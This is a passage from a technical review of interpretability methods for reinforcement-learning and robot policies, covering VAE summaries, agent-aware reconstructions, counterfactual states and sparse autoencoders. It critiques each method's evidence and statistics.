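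The decoded pictures can also mislead. Suppose a cluster contains three frames with paddle and ball positions (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). If the program takes the median of each dimension separately, it gets (0, 0), which puts both objects in the middle, an arrangement none of the three frames shows. The ball may also be missing from the picture, since the VAE may never have encoded it.

### Nine participants and five games

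In the pilot study, nine people aged 22 to 45 each worked online for about 45 minutes. All had a background in computer science, but none was an expert in reinforcement learning. For each question, they watched an animation of an agent's play and chose the matching trajectory from six options. The options were shown either as full animations or as summaries in the map and slider. After a tutorial with handwritten digits, each person answered one question with each display for each game (Breakout, Q*bert, Amidar, Space Invaders and Boxing).

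Participants' accuracy, confidence and difficulty ratings did not differ significantly between the displays in any game. Takagi and colleagues suggest that the summaries keep the important information about behaviour, but warn that many of the results are preliminary because the sample is small.

With nine answers per display in each game, the sample is too small to support the claim that the displays work equally well. If seven people had answered correctly with one display and two with the other, Fisher's exact test, which the researchers used, would give p = 0.057, which is not significant. If the true accuracies were 80 and 50 per cent, a study of this size would detect the difference only about 15 per cent of the time.

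To show that two displays are equivalent, a researcher has to choose the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the data rule out anything larger. If seven of the nine had been right with each display, the approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference would still run from 38 percentage points in favour of the summaries to 38 points against them.

The study had nine participants, which is enough to find usability problems. Most found the interface useful, and they used the slider more often than the map. Several found the map cluttered or hard to follow. One saw no purpose in the map and skimmed through the pictures, comparing them with the animation. Another said that the missing frames required "a mental leap".

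This kind of skimming casts doubt on the task, because people can match pictures without understanding why the agent acts as it does. The task also doesn't test whether they know what the agent responds to or what it would do in a new situation. A third display, with frames taken at regular intervals from the recording, would show whether the VAE and the clustering add anything.

### Blurry reconstructions in CoinRun

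Pandev drew conclusions about perception from a similar setup. Five agents each trained for a million steps on ten levels of CoinRun. One was a DQN, which Mnih and colleagues introduced, and another used PPO. The other three also received a curiosity reward, which is larger when a network fails to predict something about the new frame. Pandev then trained a VAE with 32 latent dimensions and the ordinary ELBO on each agent's frames.

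The reconstructions were sharp for two of the curious agents and blurry for the DQN. Pandev took the blur as a sign that the DQN had "underdeveloped or noisy latent encodings". This does not follow, because once the VAE's design and settings are fixed, its features depend on only two things:

features = V(frames, seed)

The agent's weights don't appear in this formula and affect the features only through the actions that determine which frames the game produces. Two agents that produce the same frames therefore get the same features, even if their networks compute different things.

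Suppose one agent reaches the coin by responding to the platforms and enemies on the screen, while another recognises the level from its opening frame and then repeats a memorised sequence of moves, ignoring every later frame. If both make the same moves, their recordings are identical, so VAEs trained on them with the same seed are identical too. A single agent can also get two different VAEs if the researcher changes the seed, as the large study by Locatello and colleagues showed.

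The blur could have several causes unrelated to the DQN's network. The frames might vary too much for 32 dimensions, contain more fine detail, or include too few distinct scenes for the VAE to learn from. Pandev's results are evidence against too much variety. The DQN's recordings had the lowest trajectory entropy of the five (3.73, compared with 4.91 for the highest), which means its states were the least spread out. But trajectory entropy is calculated from the VAE's latent vectors, so a badly trained VAE could have lowered it.

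The clustering scores have the same limitation. The silhouette score, which is higher when points lie close to their own cluster and far from the others, ranged from 0.28 for the DQN to 0.46 for one of the curious agents. A high score could simply mean that the agent's frames came from levels that look different. Pandev also found that the DQN scored well on another clustering measure, and warned against relying on such measures alone.

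At one point Pandev correctly describes this analysis as one of "each agent's state distribution", since a separate VAE shows which situations an agent gets into and how often. A single VAE trained on all five agents' frames would work better for this than five VAEs whose axes and scales differ. A researcher could then count how many of each agent's frames fall into each region of the shared latent space. If the DQN always died at the first gap, for example, none of its frames would show the end of the level. That would be a sound finding about its behaviour, but the researcher would have to test the DQN itself to learn whether it distinguishes a gap from solid ground.

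### Playing on the reconstructions

One such test is to let the agent play on the VAE's reconstructions instead of the real frames. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this with an ordinary VAE and with a modified one whose training uses the agent's network. The modified VAE minimises

Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² + η ‖A(x) − A(x̂)‖² + λ KL

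Here A(x) is the agent's output for the frame x, and wᵢ is the share of the agent's total sensitivity that falls on pixel i. The researchers compute this sensitivity from the gradient of the policy's output with respect to the pixels. In a frame of 84 by 84 pixels, a ball of four pixels normally has 0.06 per cent of the weight in the reconstruction term. If 40 per cent of the agent's sensitivity falls on the ball, it has 40 per cent of the weight. The term with η penalises reconstructions that change the agent's output.

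The table shows average scores over 20 runs. Within each game the agent is the same, and only its input changes.

| What the agent received | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructions from an ordinary VAE | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Reconstructions with pixel weights only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Reconstructions from the full method | 14 | 109 | 31 |
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |

In Pong, the ordinary VAE lowers the agent's score by 22 points. Rupprecht and colleagues attribute this drop to the ball, which an ordinary VAE mostly fails to capture. An explanation of this agent based on an ordinary VAE's features would therefore omit something the agent needs. The full method eliminates the drop in Pong, but in Q*bert it recovers less than half of the original score.

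If the agent scores lower when it plays on the VAE's reconstructions, that doesn't prove that the latent vector lacks information, since the agent may also react badly to blurred frames, which it never saw in training. If the agent plays well, the reconstructions keep what it needs in the situations it reaches, though the latent vector may also contain details that the agent ignores.

Rupprecht and colleagues built their VAE to generate situations that reveal weaknesses. They start from a random point in latent space and adjust it until the agent's output on the decoded frame meets a chosen target. A penalty keeps the point within the region that the VAE was trained on. For an agent that estimates a value q for each action, one target is to minimise

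Σ qᵢ exp(k qᵢ) / Σ exp(k qᵢ)

This is a smooth approximation of the highest action value, and k sets how closely it follows the maximum. With k = 1 and action values of 2 and 0, it equals 1.76. Minimising it produces frames in which the agent assigns a low value even to the best action.

In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. When the researchers searched for frames that made each action look valuable, many of the frames they found showed low oxygen, whatever the action. They inferred that the agent had not learned to surface when oxygen was low. They then watched it play and found that it died mainly from suffocation, not collisions.

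They also trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed carefully. The frames generated as bad for the agent showed cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed an imminent collision with a person. When they moved the agent to a simulator with distracted pedestrians, it ran people over. The VAE might have failed to draw such a collision because its training frames contained few or none. The generated frames were therefore only a reason to suspect the agent, and the evidence came from the second simulator. The studies with separate VAEs do not form a guess from pictures and then test it against the agent's behaviour.

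### Counterfactual states

A counterfactual state is a minimally changed version of the current frame in which the agent would choose a different action. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, generate such frames for Atari agents. They wanted an alternative to heatmaps of important pixels, partly because other researchers had found that some heatmap methods give the same result after the network's weights are randomised.

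Olson and colleagues start with the 256 numbers in the agent's last hidden layer, from which the agent computes its action probabilities. They compress these into 128 numbers with a Wasserstein autoencoder, a relative of the VAE that matches the overall distribution of codes to a fixed one. They checked that the agent scored as well as before when it chose actions from the reconstructed numbers.

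To find out what would make the agent take another action a′, the program starts from the current code w₀ and searches for a code w that minimises

‖w − w₀‖² + log( 1 − π(a′ | w) )

The squared distance keeps the new code close to the old one, and the logarithm falls as the probability of a′ rises. The agent's last layer converts the new code into new action probabilities. A generator then produces a frame from these probabilities and 16 other numbers that describe the original frame. During training, another network learns to predict the agent's action from the 16 numbers, and the encoder learns to prevent this. Anything in the generated frame related to the choice of action must therefore come from the action probabilities.

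This ties the picture to the agent more closely than a separate VAE does, but still indirectly. The generator receives the action probabilities, not the hidden layer, so it learns which objects tend to accompany which probabilities in recorded play. If the agent moves left because of a bullet, and an alien is usually above the bullet, the generator may change the alien too. The generator also produces one colour frame, whereas the agent receives four grey ones. The search does not guarantee that the agent would choose a′ if it received the new frame in the game.

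Olson and colleagues tested the method with 60 people who were not experts in machine learning. They trained a normal agent for Space Invaders and a flawed one, whose input hid the part of the screen that shows its own ship. The two agents had almost the same average score. Participants watched a video of each agent and then studied 20 explanations. Before and after the explanations, they said which agent was flawed and what it could not see. Half of them received counterfactual states as explanations, and the other half received real frames, chosen by searching 25 million recorded frames for the nearest match in which the agent acted differently.

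| Explanation | Found the flawed agent from videos | Found it after explanations | Also named the flaw after explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual states | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Nearest real frames | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

The agents differed in what they could perceive, but nobody in the group that later received counterfactual states could name the flaw from videos of the agents playing. A separate VAE summarises the same kind of recording, so it would probably have the same difficulty.

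The improvement from 17 to 27 is unlikely to be due to chance. The published test doesn't account for the same people answering twice, but an exact paired test gives p of about 0.02 even under the least favourable assumption about who changed their answer. The fall from 19 to 14 is not significant (p = 0.14), so it only weakly supports the researchers' remark that no explanation is better than a bad one.

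The study also favoured the method, because Olson and colleagues used a stronger setting for the flawed agent that made the changes in its pictures more visible. Some participants may therefore have noticed a difference in style. This can't easily explain how 18 people identified the ship, which never moved in the flawed agent's counterfactual states. The result covers one game and one flaw, which the researchers chose after viewers had easily spotted several other flaws.

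In another study, 30 people rated how real the pictures looked on a scale from 1 to 6. Counterfactual states averaged 4.00 and real frames 4.97. The difference was not statistically significant, but as with the nine participants above, that doesn't show the two look equally real. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that small objects such as shots sometimes vanish from the pictures, even though their training ignores tiny pixel errors to keep easy background pixels from dominating the loss. One picture from Seaquest contained two submarines, which never happens in the game.

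*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a method with these components as the first to generate counterfactuals for such agents. It also covers GANterfactual-RL, a later method that works with any type of agent, and notes that few methods exist.

### Sparse autoencoders on robot policies

Another way to study an agent without labels is to compress its activations, the numbers that a layer of its network produces, instead of its frames. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. It turns an activation vector h into a code z, most of whose entries are zero, and rebuilds h from the code:

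z = TopK( W h + b ),  ĥ = V z + c

TopK keeps the largest K entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make ĥ close to h. Each entry of z is called a feature, and a column of V gives its direction in the layer. A sparse code is often longer than the activation vector but has only a few nonzero entries at a time, whereas a VAE's latent vector is short and uses nearly every active dimension for every image.

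*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains why this design is used. A policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes parts of many quantities, and one quantity, such as a gripper's action, is spread over several coordinates.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates but represents three quantities, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activation (1.41, 1.41) could come from the first two quantities, each at strength 1.41, or from the third at strength 2. Training a sparse autoencoder favors the second explanation because it needs one active feature instead of two.

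The same preference for sparse codes distinguishes a code from its rotations. Turning the code (2, 0) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41), which is equally probable under a VAE's round Gaussian prior but has two active entries instead of one. Sparsity is still an assumption about the data, and it suits quantities that are usually absent, such as contact with an object. A paddle's position is present in every frame, so a sparse autoencoder would probably divide it among many features, each active for a small range of positions.

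Much of the recent work studies vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tested sparse autoencoders on two of them, OpenVLA and π0.5. Like Rupprecht and colleagues, they first checked whether the policy still worked with a reconstruction in place of the original. They replaced the activations of one layer with their reconstruction and measured the share of simulated tasks the robot completed.

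| Policy and layer | Share of variance rebuilt | Success with original activations | Success with rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 0.999 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 0.995 | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 vision-language part, layer 16 | 0.996 | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action part, layer 17 | 0.959 | 96.4% | 97.2% |

At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction kept 99.9 per cent of the variance, but the robot failed every task. Jin and colleagues explain that OpenVLA picks each movement from a fixed list of values, so a small error can change the choice, and these errors build up as the robot moves. As with the small ball in Pong, a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the code keeps what the policy needs.

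They then looked for features that matter to behaviour without naming them first. A program used the path of the robot's hand to find the moments where the movement changes, and grouped similar moments into events, such as a grasp or a release. It ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at these events. The researchers switched off one feature at a time, leaving the rest of the activation vector unchanged. In layer 31 of OpenVLA, average success fell from 68.0 to 48.8 per cent when they switched off a top-ranked feature, but was 68.7 per cent when they switched off a randomly chosen one. This is good evidence that the policy uses the top-ranked features, because the comparison with random ones controls for the effect of the edit itself.

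In the vision-language part of π0.5, switching off a single feature changed success by less than 3 percentage points. In the action part, switching off the top-ranked features reduced success to between 0 and 15 per cent, whichever ranking the researchers used. The test therefore showed that these features matter, but it did not distinguish one event from another.

Strengthening a feature had more specific effects. Multiplying one feature in the action part by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on average, and it still completed all 30 trials. But the researchers picked this feature at random, so their ranking had not identified it as important. On a real robot arm they kept the edits small because large ones could cause dangerous movements. Suppressing features in one layer moved the arm further from the coloured chips it was supposed to approach, and the effects in earlier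 layers were noisier.

These experiments edit the policy's own activations, so they show more directly than any experiment on a separate VAE that the policy uses a feature. But a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, not images, so it doesn't produce images of its features as a VAE's decoder does. People therefore have to name each feature by looking at the moments when it is active, often with help from labels.

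Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, studied features from seven robot policies, four of which learn to predict the future as well as to act. They labelled a sample of the features by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest into three types. "Memorized" features are specific to a few episodes, "reactive" ones follow the current situation, and "predictive" ones carry information about what comes next. Among features of the current image, the predictive share was 17.0 per cent in LingBot-VA, which predicts the future before acting, and at most 1.2 per cent in the three policies that don't predict the future. The share varied widely among the four that do, and was only 2.7 per cent in Cosmos Policy.

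Mai and colleagues describe the labels as weak and the evidence as associative, and they tested only in simulation. They didn't switch the features off, so the policy may not use a feature that is predictive in their classifier.

Other researchers tie features to outcomes or decisions from the start. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) uses a code of 2,048 features, with at most 64 active at once, to look for patterns that accompany success and failure in 500 robot runs. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an agent that chooses shapes and buckets in a game. Its training objective also requires the sparse code to predict the agent's scores for each action, much as Rupprecht and colleagues required their VAE to preserve the agent's output. To test whether a feature deserves a name, the researchers compute its precision:

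precision = P( concept applies | feature is active )

If a feature is active in 50 decisions and the agent selects a star in 45 of them, its precision for "selects a star" is 0.9. Precision is easy to understand, but someone has to define the concepts first, so a feature that matches none of them stays unnamed. Jin and colleagues asked a vision-language model to describe their events and used the descriptions mainly for inspection. They report that the meaning of individual features is still unclear.
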